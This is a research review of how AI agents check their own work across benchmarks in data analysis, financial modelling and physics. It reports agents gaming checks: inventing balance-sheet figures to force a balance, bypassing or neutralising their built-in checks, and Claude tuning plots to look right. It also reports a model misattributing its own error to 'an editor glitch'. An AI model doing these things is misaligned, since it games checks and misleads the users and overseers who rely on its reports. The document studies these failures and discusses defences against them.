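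On reading-comprehension questions, Llama 4 Scout gave its own inferior answers an average 35.3% probability of being the better answer, only 6.5 percentage points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. Qwen2.5-7B gave its own inferior answers 6.5 points less than it gave others'. When Roytburg and colleagues reproduced four earlier studies with this comparison, only about half of the results were still statistically significant. Some favouritism remained, but weak judging explained much of what researchers had attributed to favouritism.

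Style may explain some of the rest. Wataoka and Takahashi (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that models gave higher ratings than people did to text that was predictable to them, whoever had written it. If style does contribute, hiding the author's name would not remove the preference, and a similar model might share it.

These results can be reconciled with those of Khullar and colleagues, who kept the author the same and changed where the code appeared. A user can avoid that effect by starting a new session, but this doesn't give the model knowledge it lacks.

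### Errors shared between models

A different model may have the missing knowledge. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems, with models checking their own answers, those of related models and those of other model families. They measured the benefit as

gain = (share of accepted answers that are right) − (share of all answers that are right)

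Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right, and the checker accepts 76 of those and 8 of the 20 wrong ones. Then 76 of the 84 accepted answers are right, so accuracy is about 10 percentage points higher among accepted answers than among all 100. If the checker accepts 16 of the wrong answers instead of 8, the gain drops to about 3 points.

Checks by a model from another family gave the largest gains, and self-checks gave the smallest. Models that solved more problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family. A checker will naturally approve a mistake it would make itself, so this need not be favouritism. Checkers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions were more similar to their own.

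Gains were also larger in mathematics and logic than in factual recall, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. Checking a financial model requires both mathematics, to reconcile its totals, and recall of definitions, to know which values to compare.

Models from different developers can still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. Among 71 models on the first, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Among 349 models on the second, where most questions had more options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even after accounting for shared companies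 and designs.

These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong. If a second model correctly answers 60 of the 100 questions that the first got wrong, and repeats the first model's answer on 60% of the other 40, the two share 24 errors. The second model can still expose the other 76. Tan and colleagues report even less overlap on a stricter measure, with Llama 3.1 70B consistently making the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had made a self-consistent one.

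Models' errors can overlap much more in a specialized field. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but voting could not show which one. A dissenting answer may therefore be worth checking even when most models agree.

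Near-unanimous agreement on a "wrong" answer can also mean the answer key is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 models answered incorrectly. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same option, and the study attributes such agreement to flaws in the test.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers from other developers on the same 30 pieces of work and 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by Claude Opus 4.6, which had written the work, together found 64 errors (43%). One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 (57%). In the 29 pieces where all the reviews had succeeded, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52% of the errors, and the mixed pair's lead over them was not statistically significant. GPT-5.4 may therefore have helped as much by being a better reviewer as by being a different model.

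These are also among the better results, which varied with the runs Song paired. The mixed pair found 45% to 57% of the errors, and the two Claude reviews found 30% to 43%. Even the best mixed pair missed 65 of the 150 errors. An unaudited program matched findings to errors, partly by Korean keywords, so it may have undercounted the errors Claude found, because many of Claude's reviews were in English.

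A weaker second model may not help. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 20% to 24% of the errors in a single review, compared with Claude's 27%. A reviewer from another developer can also raise false alarms about unfamiliar features or tools. Of 1,995 findings by other developers' models that matched no planted error, 136 were claims that a feature or tool did not exist, apparently because it was missing from the reviewer's training data.

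### What each method catches, misses and costs

The table applies these findings to a financial calculation.

| Method | Catches | Misses | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up sources | Wrong facts and inputs | Errors in the source, or in how the model uses it | Searches and about two to four model calls |
| Assertions in code | Broken totals and impossible values | Wrong definitions that give possible values | A few lines of code |
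| Tests with independent expected results | Wrong formulas, in the cases tested | Untested cases and errors in the expected results | Time to find the expected results |
| Repeated runs | Slips that vary between runs | Misconceptions that recur in every run | One full calculation per run |
| Recalculation by another method | Errors in steps the methods do not share | Wrong inputs that both methods use | A second calculation and its design |
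| Fresh review by the same model | Some errors it approved in the original conversation | Errors due to missing knowledge | One new session |
| Review by another strong model | Some errors specific to the first model | Errors that both models make | One review, and time to sort out false alarms |

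## Tests on realistic data analysis and financial modelling

Most of the experiments so far used short problems with one known answer. In real work, an agent may have to analyse a table with a thousand rows or build a workbook with thousands of linked cells, and it has to decide for itself which figures to check. A wrong result can come from bad data, faulty analysis, or mistakes in how the agent builds the spreadsheet.

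### Bad values in tables

In *RADAR*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how models handle bad data. They collected 53 questions about real tables, such as what the average taxi fare per mile was, and planted one kind of flaw at a time in up to 10% of the rows. Any calculation that ignored the flaw would give a wrong answer or none at all. In the prompt, they told the models to watch for all five kinds of flaw, but not whether a given table contained one. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from four of the models when they could run code.

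| Model | No flaw | Missing values | Placeholders such as 9999 | Outliers | Mixed formats | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98.1 | 37.7 | 41.5 | 60.4 | 73.6 | 30.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9 | 39.6 | 47.2 | 64.6 | 64.2 | 48.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.9 | 73.6 | 54.7 | 64.6 | 73.6 | 44.6 |
| o4-mini | 100 | 50.9 | 54.7 | 83.3 | 79.2 | 41.1 |

Contradictions, such as a taxi ride that ends before it starts, were the hardest type of flaw for three of these four models. To find one, a model has to think of comparing several columns, whereas a program can find a $10,000 fare by sorting just one. Gu and colleagues also saw models run generic routines, such as dropping every row with a missing value, without working out what was wrong with the table.

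These scores understate how often the models noticed a flaw, because a model also had to repair it correctly. If a body mass index was missing, for example, the model had to calculate it from the person's height and weight. With code, o4-mini was right on 67.6% of the flawed tables where it had to drop rows, but on only 44.8% of those where it had to calculate a value from other cells.

All of these models are more than a year old. *SleuthBench* (Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer ones, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on public tables of 1,000 rows with planted patterns. The models answered 83.8% of the data-quality questions correctly, with individual scores from 77.6% to 86.8%. These results aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because each question described the problem to look for. In one, the models had to find a stated number of rows whose outcomes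 looked normal for the whole table but odd given the row's other values. Current models can therefore find most such problems when a user describes them, but the test doesn't measure whether they would look unprompted.

The same models did much worse on questions about how the columns affect an outcome, with 41.9% correct. They got 51.0% right when the question used statistical terms and 32.8% when it described the same problem in business language, as many users would. When Jia and colleagues supplied precomputed statistics, including each column's estimated effect, accuracy on these questions rose to 68.0%, while accuracy on data quality barely changed. The main difficulty was probably deciding which of many possible relationships to examine.

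A strange pattern in the data can also be genuine. Jia and colleagues modelled one of their planted patterns on hospital records in which pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than those without it. An earlier study attributed this to faster admission to intensive care and more aggressive treatment. A sign check would flag the result even though the calculation is correct. It would still be wrong to conclude that asthma protects people from pneumonia.

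An agent may also get bad data from one of its tools. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agents on 120 scenarios in which a tool malfunctioned. In 40 of them, the tool returned stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data without an error message. The best agent handled 29 of these 40 properly, compared with 76 of the other 80. In one scenario, the user asked for India's current population and the tool supplied a figure from the 2011 census. Three agents reported that figure as current, while the other two read the year next to it and found a more recent figure.

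A sense check cannot catch some of these faults. In an example from *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), a tool swaps the labels of two stores, so the agent reports Store B's revenue of $450,000 as Store A's. The amount is plausible for either store, so the agent could find the swap only by checking the original table. The paper also cites a finding by Wu and colleagues that self-checks do not necessarily improve the recommendations of financial agents whose tools return manipulated data.

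### Two checks on an agent's conclusion

An agent can start with good data and still draw a conclusion that the data don't support. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) developed two checks for this problem in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*. Both apply to yes-or-no questions about a dataset, such as whether schools with fewer students per teacher get better results. The agent analyses the data and answers with a number from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes).

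The first check tests whether the agent says "yes" consistently when the researchers make changes that should not affect the answer. They ran the agent 100 times on each dataset, 20 times with each of five changes:

- adding irrelevant columns
- replacing the column names with generic ones such as "feature1"
- shuffling the names among the columns
- telling the agent that the answer is probably yes
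- telling it that the answer is probably no

They then drew 10,000 random samples of 100 answers from these 100, with repeats allowed, and calculated the mean of each sample. The dataset passed if fewer than 5% of the means were 50 or below.

Shuffling the column names could lead an analyst who trusted them to test the wrong column. But the kind of change explained less than 6% of the variation in the answers to any question, so nearly all of the variation must have come from differences between runs with the same kind of change.

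The second check tests whether the agent's answers depend on the data at all. Rewolinski and colleagues shuffled every column separately, so that the values in a row no longer belonged together and any relationship between columns disappeared, except by chance. They ran the agent another 100 times on the shuffled data, with the same five changes, and measured how much the two sets of answers overlapped:

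overlap = ∫ min(*f*(*x*), *g*(*x*)) d*x*

Here *f* and *g* are smoothed distributions of the answers on real and shuffled data. The overlap is 0 if the distributions share no values and 1 if they are identical. A dataset passed if its overlap was below 0.2.

Suppose the agent answers about 70 in 70% of the runs on real data and about 30 in the other 30%, but always answers about 30 on shuffled data. Its mean on real data is 58, which passes the first check. The overlap is about 0.3, because 30% of the answers on real data look like the answers on shuffled data, so the dataset fails the second check.

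Rewolinski and colleagues tested GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI model for coding agents, on 11 datasets from published research.

| Question | Mean answer, real data | Mean answer, shuffled data | Overlap | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do better-looking instructors get higher student ratings? | 69.9 | 7.2 | 0.00 | Both |
| Do modern humans lose more teeth during life than other primates? | 93.9 | 26.5 | 0.02 | Both |
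| Do darker-skinned footballers get more red cards? | 64.3 | 23.2 | 0.05 | Both |
| Do age, sex and help affect how well chimpanzees crack nuts? | 70.0 | 30.4 | 0.07 | Both |
| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 53.5 | 29.8 | 0.10 | Both |
| Do schools with fewer students per teacher get better results? | 55.8 | 17.3 | 0.28 | First only |
| Do group size and location affect contests between monkey groups? | 29.9 | 24.5 | 0.54 | Neither |
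| Do people take fewer precautions against hurricanes with feminine names? | 27.6 | 21.1 | 0.55 | Neither |
| Does a simplified page layout help people with dyslexia read faster? | 21.4 | 24.6 | 0.68 | Neither |
| Does having children reduce extramarital affairs? | 20.5 | 30.5 | 0.75 | Neither |
| Does children's copying of others vary with culture and age? | 34.5 | 31.9 | 0.84 | Neither |

The checks test whether a "yes" has support, so they can't establish that a "no" is correct. The agent mostly answered "no" to these questions, so the five datasets that failed both checks may not reflect errors by the agent.

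The mortgage question passed the second check and the school question failed it, although their means on real data are almost the same. The answers to the school question varied more and overlapped more with the answers on noise. But this result depends on the limit of 0.2 that the researchers chose. With a limit of 0.3, the school question would have passed too.

A user who runs the agent once doesn't see this variation. A single run could produce a "yes" for each of the 11 questions, including the six that failed at least one check. Eight of the datasets reached a stable classification within five to ten runs. The school question needed more than 50 runs on real data and the mortgage question about 100, so the checks need the most runs when the evidence is close.

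To test the checks themselves, the researchers made artificial outcomes in which the other columns explained none, 1% or 10% of the variation. The agent's answers generally moved towards "yes" as the relationship got stronger, except on the questions about affairs and reading speed, where the relationship was the reverse of the one in the question.

Some of the agent's errors on shuffled data should have been easy to catch. In one run on the question about affairs, it found that 25.7% of people without children and 24.7% of people with children had had an affair. Its two tests gave p-values of 0.78 and 0.87, so differences at least this large would be common by chance alone. Yet in the same reply, the agent wrote that the data provided evidence of a link and answered 80.

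In other runs, the agent tried several analyses and relied on the most favourable one. On the shuffled chimpanzee data, one analysis suggested that sex mattered, another found no effects, and the agent answered 60. An agent that runs five independent tests on noise has a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of getting at least one p-value below the usual 5% threshold.

A wrong conclusion can pass both checks. Suppose the women in the mortgage data had lower incomes than the men and the agent didn't adjust for income. It would find a difference in approvals in every run on the real data and none after shuffling, so a wrong claim about gender would pass. Repeating a merger valuation also won't reveal an error if the agent confuses enterprise value with equity value in every run.

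The results of these checks also depend on what counts as no effect. When the comparison data contained a weak relationship that explained 1% of the variation, the red-card and mortgage questions no longer passed the checks, because the agent tended to say "yes" to the weak relationship too. A user who only cares about effects large enough to act on would want this stricter comparison.

Human analysts disagree too. In an earlier project, 29 teams of researchers analysed the same red-card data. Rewolinski and colleagues had three data scientists score the teams' reports on the 0 to 100 scale, and 76% of the reports counted as a "yes", compared with 86% of the agent's runs. The human scores were more spread out than the agent's. At least for this question, some of the variation comes from the difficulty of the analysis rather than a defect of language models.

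### Stated confidence and stability

Running 200 analyses for one question is expensive, so Rewolinski and colleagues tested whether an agent could judge how stable a conclusion is from a single analysis. They gave each finished analysis, including its code, to a second GPT-5.2-Codex agent. They asked it to imagine repeating the analysis 100 times with slightly different but reasonable choices, and to estimate how many of the repeats would give a higher answer. They compared its estimate with the share of the actual runs that gave a higher answer.

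The rank correlation between the two (1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relationship) was 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data. Most of the estimates fell between 30 and 70. Rewolinski and colleagues conclude that self-assessment can't replace repeated runs.

This is good evidence against using these estimates to measure stability, but weaker evidence that the agent can't tell stable conclusions from shaky ones. On the question about instructors' looks, the answers had a standard deviation of only 3.5 points, so the share of repeats that would come out above or below a given answer depended on differences that hardly matter. A reviewer could correctly believe that the agent would say "yes" every time and still estimate that share badly. The reviewer also couldn't run any analyses. A better test would be to ask the reviewer how many of the 100 repeats would end in a "yes".

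Practitioners have a similar impression of agents' confidence. Slides from *Augmenting financial modelling with AI*, a webinar by the accountancy body ICAEW, describe AI agents as "extremely overconfident" and say the agents give different answers to the same problem at different times. The slides are a useful account of experience, but they don't measure how often either problem occurs.

### Financial models built from scratch

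Unlike a yes-or-no question, which has one conclusion, a financial model contains many linked results, and an error in one cell can change hundreds of others. In *FrontierFinance*, Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave agents 25 financial modelling tasks, five for each of five kinds of model. One task was to model the buyout of the games company Electronic Arts. For each task, the agents had to find the company's financial data themselves, make assumptions and build a complete workbook.

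Finance professionals wrote a marking scheme with up to 140 criteria for each kind of financial model. Errors that would take a lot of work to fix lost more points, and an output could fail outright, for example if it contained no formulas. Experts graded GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and human professionals on ten of the tasks, two of each kind. The table shows the average scores.

| Kind of model | Human expert | GPT-5.4 | Opus 4.6 |
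|---|---|---|---|
| Merger | 75.3% | 75.3% | 74.3% |
| Linked financial statements | 72.5% | 61.5% | 52.1% |
| Leveraged buyout | 73.3% | 69.4% | 55.7% |
| Lending | 77.9% | 73.7% | 67.0% |
| Discounted cash flow | 86.8% | 74.6% | 59.9% |
| All ten tasks | 77.2% | 70.9% | 61.8% |

The agents took about an hour or less per task on average, compared with 18.3 hours for the humans. The graders judged that two of GPT-5.4's ten workbooks, six of Opus 4.6's and one of the humans' would take longer to repair than to redo from scratch, so a score of 70% doesn't mean that 70% of a workbook is ready to use. There were only two tasks for each kind of financial model, so the equal scores on mergers could easily be due to chance.

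Krumdick and colleagues found that neither agent meaningfully checked its own work, even for basic consistency. Opus 4.6 often opened and looked at its spreadsheets before handing them in, but evidently didn't test the figures. The agents sometimes bypassed the checks they did build in, or set them up so that they had no effect. Krumdick and colleagues didn't count how often this happened, so their finding describes the ten graded tasks and is not an error rate.

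A model was also a poor substitute for the expert graders. Krumdick and colleagues had Sonnet 4.6 grade the agents' work on all 25 tasks, and it gave GPT-5.4 an average of 87.5% and Opus 4.6 an average of 83.0%. These averages cover more tasks than the experts graded, but Sonnet also gave higher scores than the experts on the tasks that both had graded. Giving Sonnet the detailed marking scheme raised the correlation between its scores and the experts' from 0.20 to 0.62.

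### Balance sheets made to balance

A balance sheet lists what a company owns (its assets) and how it paid for them (its debts and the owners' equity). The two totals must be equal, and comparing them is one of the best checks in accounting. In the study's most serious failure, the agents made the totals match in several workbooks by inserting implausible, invented values.

Suppose a company starts the year with 100 in cash and equipment worth 200. These assets of 300 equal its debts of 120 plus its equity of 180. During the year it makes a profit of 40, after deducting 20 for wear on the equipment, called depreciation. Depreciation lowers profit but doesn't use any cash, so if nothing else happens, cash rises by 60 and the equipment's value falls by 20.

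If an agent forgets to add the depreciation back, its model will show cash increasing by only 40. The table shows the year-end figures in the correct model, in the model with this error, and in the model after the agent invents an asset to close the gap.

| | Correct | Error left visible | Error with invented asset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 160 | 140 | 140 |
| Equipment | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| "Other assets" | 0 | 0 | 20 |
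| Total assets | 340 | 320 | 340 |
| Debts and equity | 340 | 340 | 340 |
| Difference | 0 | −20 | 0 |

In the middle column, the difference reveals an error and also suggests where it is, because it equals the depreciation. In the last column, cash is still 20 too low, but the difference has disappeared. If the agent makes the same mistake in each of five years, cash will be 100 too low, and the company will appear to own 100 of something that doesn't exist. Any valuation or loan schedule that uses the cash flow will also be wrong.

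The check works because the two totals come from separate calculations, so an error in one usually makes them differ. The invented figure ends this independence. Its value is always

invented asset = (debts + equity) − (all other assets)

and adding it makes the difference zero whatever the error is. A test that gives the same result for a correct workbook and a wrong one provides no information. It is also worse than having no test, because a reader who sees that the balance sheet balances may decide not to look any further.

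Some balancing figures are legitimate. A modeller may assume that the company borrows from a credit line whenever its cash runs short. The loan has a limit and charges interest, and the borrowed money is recorded as cash, so the totals will still differ if there is an error elsewhere. But even when no figure has been forced in to make the totals match, checking that they match misses many errors. If the profit forecast is 30 too high and the extra profit also goes into cash, both sides rise by 30 and still match.

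Krumdick and colleagues say that the agents inserted the values merely to satisfy the requirement that the balance sheet balance. Asking for a balanced sheet therefore creates a risk, because inventing a figure takes far less work than finding the error. It would probably be safer to ask the agent to show the difference between the two sides in a separate row and explain it if it isn't zero.

Another way to check a workbook is to change an input, for instance by doubling the price to see whether revenue doubles. This doesn't work if the workbook contains fixed numbers instead of formulas. *MBABench* (2026) shows a workbook in which Claude's Excel add-in had typed in every value, including revenue, which should have been calculated as the number of orders times the price. Changing the price in such a workbook doesn't change the revenue, so the user learns that the formula is missing but not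 whether the revenue was right.

### Commercial spreadsheet tools

Firms that sell financial services or training have also run less formal comparisons. For *Putting AI to the Test* (2026), the consultancy Ankura gave identical prompts to five spreadsheet tools: Claude for Excel, Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT in Excel, and the free and paid versions of Shortcut. Each tool built a long-range plan, a 13-week cash flow forecast and a customer profitability analysis for a fictional retailer with revenue of about $180 million.

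All five tools produced structurally complete models in seven to ten minutes, but none was ready for use. Every tool either got basic formulas wrong or produced an incomplete or inconsistent structure. The testers made a single pass with each tool and never asked it to check or correct its work. Ankura expects that further prompts would improve the results. The comparison therefore measures the quality of first drafts, not how well the tools find errors when a user asks.

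The scores come from Shortcut (2026), the company that makes the winning product. Its paid version came first with an overall score of 3.3, followed by Claude for Excel with 2.9 and Copilot with 2.5. The page ranks Shortcut's free version fourth and ChatGPT last, which contradicts its own table, where the free version scores 1.6 and ChatGPT 1.9.

*Ranking the Best AI Tools for Financial Modeling*, by the training company Wall Street Prep, also put Shortcut first, with a score of 5.9 out of 10. But it rated Shortcut below a lower-tier human analyst and warned that AI tools make errors in places where people don't usually look.

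### Newer agents and checks that cannot fail

The latest models do better on easy workbooks but still make many errors on harder ones. *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 agents on 101 financial modelling tasks, using models that included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the project. To pass a task, an agent had to get every answer right and meet nearly all of more than 100 other criteria, many about the workbook's layout and ease of review. The best agent passed 16% of the tasks.

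The low pass rate is partly due to these other criteria. On numerical accuracy alone, the best agent got every answer right on 59% of the tasks of medium or greater difficulty, and on 45% of the hardest ones. Even this standard is demanding, because one wrong answer fails the task and a single task can have 130 questions.

Newer agents often add checks to their workbooks, but many of these checks can't detect an error. In one task, GPT-6 Astra set each forecast to the average of the past five years' values, then checked that the forecast lay between the lowest and highest of those values. An average always falls within that range, so the check would pass even if the business had changed completely. Astra generally compared its results only with other figures in the same workbook. *The Validation Gap* found the same limitation in much smaller models.

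Other checks broke without changing the workbook's overall result. Many workbooks have a master cell that displays "OK" if all the checks have passed. In a workbook by Grok 4.6, the master cell counted the checks that displayed "FAIL" and showed "OK" if there were none. A check whose formula had broken displayed an error code instead, so the master cell didn't count it. In dozens of workbooks by several agents, Poeltl and colleagues found master cells that could show "OK" despite broken checks. A safer formula would count the checks that passed and compare that number with the total.

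Poeltl and colleagues also sorted every attempt with a wrong answer by its main cause.

| Main cause | Share of wrong attempts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misread instructions | 44% | Paying a full monthly salary twice a month |
| Poor professional judgement | 28% | Comparing a profit that includes other income with a budget that leaves it out |
| Technical failure | 15% | Leaving every answer cell blank |
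| Error in building the model | 11% | Modelling 45 loan payments instead of 46 |
| Missing sense check | 2% | Letting the share of customers who use a product grow past 100% |

For the 12 Claude and GPT agents, the first two causes accounted for 85% of the wrong attempts. These agents made far fewer technical and building errors than the other eight, but they misread instructions and misjudged accounting practice at least as often.

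Sense checks could prevent more than the 2% of failures in the last row, because the table sorts errors by how they arose, and a check can also catch errors that arose in other ways. For example, an agent that pays every salary twice will report a yearly payroll of double the employees' annual salaries, and comparing the two totals would expose the mistake. The error in the budget comparison is harder to catch, because a company can easily make more profit than it planned.

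Some errors are hard to detect in the finished workbook. One task asked for a company's value on 20 July 2027. A standard spreadsheet function values the cash flows as of 31 December 2026, so an agent that uses it must then add 201 days of growth. At a discount rate of 10%, skipping this step makes the value about 5% too low. The figure still has the right sign and a believable size, and every total in the workbook reconciles.

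## Case reports and developers' own disclosures

Most benchmarks end when the agent submits its work. In ordinary use, someone may then question the result, and a few experts have described what happened when they did. Their accounts cover days of checking, which short tests can't, but each is based on only one or two projects.

### Two weeks of supervised physics

In March 2026, Anthropic, which develops Claude, published an account by Matthew Schwartz, a physics professor at Harvard. He had guided Claude Opus 4.5 through a particle physics calculation in the last two weeks of December 2025. The calculation concerned the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the debris when electrons and positrons collide. Theory predicts how often each value should occur, but the standard approximations break down at one kink in this distribution, and the task was to fix the prediction there.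 Schwartz chose a problem that suited a second-year graduate student and was confident he could solve it himself. He gave Claude only text prompts and edited none of its files.

After three days, Claude had completed 65 of 102 planned tasks and written a 20-page draft that looked professional. When Schwartz read it closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make plots match instead of looking for the errors. When he questioned a term containing ln(3), Claude replied that it had only been masking the problem. Claude could fix most of the mistakes. After a couple more days, it found no more errors when he asked it to double-check, but two serious problems remained.

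One problem was in the uncertainty band, the range around a curve that shows how far off the prediction might be. Schwartz had asked for the standard method, which combines uncertainties from three parts of the calculation, called hard, jet and soft. Claude considered the hard uncertainty too large and left it out, then adjusted the curve to make it smoother. The plot looked as one would hope, and Schwartz came to see it as too good. Claude had altered the false plot until it looked plausible, and the correct plot that Schwartz eventually published looks similar, so nobody could have told them apart by judging plausibility.

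The other problem was in the formula that all the later results depended on. Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz missed this at first and then needed hours to confirm it. Once he told Claude which part was wrong and asked it to derive that part from first principles, Claude corrected the formula and redid the calculation. As in the merger, comparing the later steps with each other would not have exposed the error.

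The table shows how the different kinds of check worked out.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| General request to look for mistakes | Found some errors, then none while serious ones remained |
| Comparing the draft with Claude's own notes, file by file | Often found formulas that didn't match |
| Standard physics cross-checks that Schwartz named | Each revealed errors in the equations or the code |
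| Deriving a result again from scratch | Exposed a relationship that Claude had asserted as linear but was quadratic |
| Review by GPT and Gemini | Caught errors, but all three models sometimes missed the same terms |

The physics cross-checks compare the result with something already known. For example, in certain limits the new prediction has to agree with an older, simpler calculation. Claude completed each check in about five minutes but didn't know which ones to run.

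Some of Claude's checks were worthless. When asked to verify that its formulas had the right limit, it wrote documents containing coefficients that weren't in the paper. It also simplified one formula to a product of two factors. The product equals the first factor whenever the second is 1, even if the physics is wrong, so this agreement could not reveal an error. Claude also tended to stop after finding one mistake, so Schwartz recommends repeating the request until it finds nothing new. That isn't enough, since Claude had already told him there were no errors while the central formula was wrong.

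This is one expert's account of one project with a model that Anthropic has since replaced several times. Anthropic benefits from the account's main claim, that Claude made Schwartz's research about ten times faster, but not from publicizing false plots, so the report of those plots is more credible.

### Explanations for random data

In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski simulated 100 people with five demographic characteristics and six measures of behaviour, all random noise. He therefore knew the right answer when he asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whether the data contained any interesting patterns.

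Claude reported that people with more education had fewer leisure activities, with a p-value of 0.019. It also suggested that flexible schedules might explain a slight increase among postgraduates. Kucharski asked whether the analysis was robust, given how many comparisons Claude had made. Claude counted about 25 tests and applied the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies a p-value by the number of tests. This raised the p-value to 0.475, and Claude withdrew the finding.

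Claude evidently knew the correction but didn't use it before reporting the result. But Kucharski's question contained the objection, so the exchange doesn't show that Claude would have found the problem if he had simply asked it to check its work. Claude may also have backed down because he questioned the result, as models often do when a user asks whether they are sure. To rule this out, he would have had to ask the same question about a pattern that was really in the data.

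Kucharski then started a new session with the same data. This time Claude reported that women averaged 12.4 leisure activities a month and men 5.8, with a p-value of 0.0001. This finding would have survived the correction for 25 tests, which raises the p-value to 0.0025. But it conflicts with the first session, in which Claude claimed to have compared all the groups and named the education pattern as the strongest. Either the first session missed a much stronger result or the second got its p-value wrong. A user with little knowledge of statistics could have spotted this conflict by making the same request twice.

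In the second session, Claude also reported that more screen time went with fewer daily steps among people aged 18 to 30 (a correlation of −0.26) but with more steps among those over 70 (+0.17). If the four age groups were about equal in size, each had about 25 people, and a correlation would have to reach about 0.4 to be statistically significant. Claude gave a reason why each finding mattered, suggesting for example that screen use in older people might be a sign of general engagement, so a reader who accepts results because they have a sensible explanation would have accepted all of them.

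### Papers that the agents' own reviews rejected

Long projects can also fail when the agent has received plenty of warnings. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was whether changing a language model's parameters could control its personality traits. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables becomes less accurate because the data have changed. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and a $3,000 budget for model use. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers on a scale from 1 to 6, giving the first a 2 and the second a 1, both clear rejections.

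The agents had flagged many of the weaknesses themselves. Each could send its draft to a subagent, a separate run of the model that saw only the finished paper and a review form. None of these reviews recommended acceptance across fifteen rounds of revision. An expert complained that the traits in the first paper looked hand-picked, a word the agent's final review had also used. In the second paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, failed to get a good detector, and concluded that no such signal would help. Both the expert and the agent's own review objected that a few failed attempts didn't justify this conclusion.

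The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Neither started over with a new approach, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The reviews listed the most damaging faults among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. One expert found the resulting text so heavily hedged that it obscured what the agent had done. A paper that admits its weaknesses can still be of little use if readers have to work out which caveats matter. The assignment may have contributed to the problem, because it required a paper and gave the agents no way to report failure.

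The reviews were also too mild, since most were "Weak Reject". Both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the reviews reflected the papers' quality. The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. A further run on the second question, with GPT-5.6 Sol instead, had similar failings, and its reviews also rejected its drafts.

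### Errors that models caught

The same agents caught some errors before any human saw them. The agent working on tables had concluded that its detectors failed, then repeated the test on a second model for tables. When the new result seemed to reverse that conclusion, the agent spot-checked the statistics, apparently without being asked, and found an error. This is the kind of check a user would want in the merger example. However, the result contradicted the paper's main finding, and an equally wrong result that supported the finding might not have prompted a check.

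The other agent compared its method with a rival one, giving both the same amount of training, and the result overturned its paper's main claim. An AI reviewer had already demanded stronger experiments, so this catch was only partly unprompted. Kirgis and colleagues examined the logs of both projects and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. The agents had started with more attractive claims and dropped them when the evidence went against them.

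The logs also contained five cases in which a subagent invented or misreported a result. The main agent, which had instructions to double-check its subagents' work, caught all five, and none reached the final drafts. The count excludes any errors that both the main agent and the people reading the logs missed.

Developers describe a few catches in their system cards, which report on the testing of new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes an expense audit in which one receipt fell under several overlapping rules, so adding up the charges would count it twice. The model identified this in its reasoning and wrote that it would include both charges and note the overlap. Such a note is useful, but a reader who uses only the total may still count the receipt twice.

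Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. When the model noticed the overlap, the descriptions referred to a grader, although the task had not mentioned one. The model may have been careful partly because it expected someone to grade its work. The evidence for this is weak, because the tool can mistranslate and the example comes from an early version of Opus 5.

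Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a simpler case. The model wrote a file that repeated one trivial line of code hundreds of times, then corrected itself and wrote a working script. It blamed "an editor glitch", although it had written the lines itself. This wrong explanation could mislead a user who wants to know whether the error will happen again.

### How errors become case reports

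Published cases are a poor guide to how often models catch their own errors. Suppose a model makes mistakes in 100 valuations. It corrects 60 of them as it works, users spot 10 of the others, and 30 go unnoticed. The 60 corrections appear only in reasoning that hardly anyone reads, and nobody can report the 30 unnoticed errors. Only the 10 that users spotted can become published cases of a model missing its own mistake. If the model had corrected only 5 errors and users had still spotted 10, the same number of cases could be published, although 85 errors would have gone unnoticed.

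People are also more likely to publish a striking failure, such as a false uncertainty band, than a routine success, such as an agent fixing a wrong cell reference. This makes models look worse than they are. But other failures may go unnoticed, which would have the opposite effect. The people who found these failures were unusually well placed to do so. Schwartz could do the calculation himself, Kucharski had made the data, and the researchers who reviewed the agents' papers had spent months on the same questions. A user without such advantages might have accepted all of these results.

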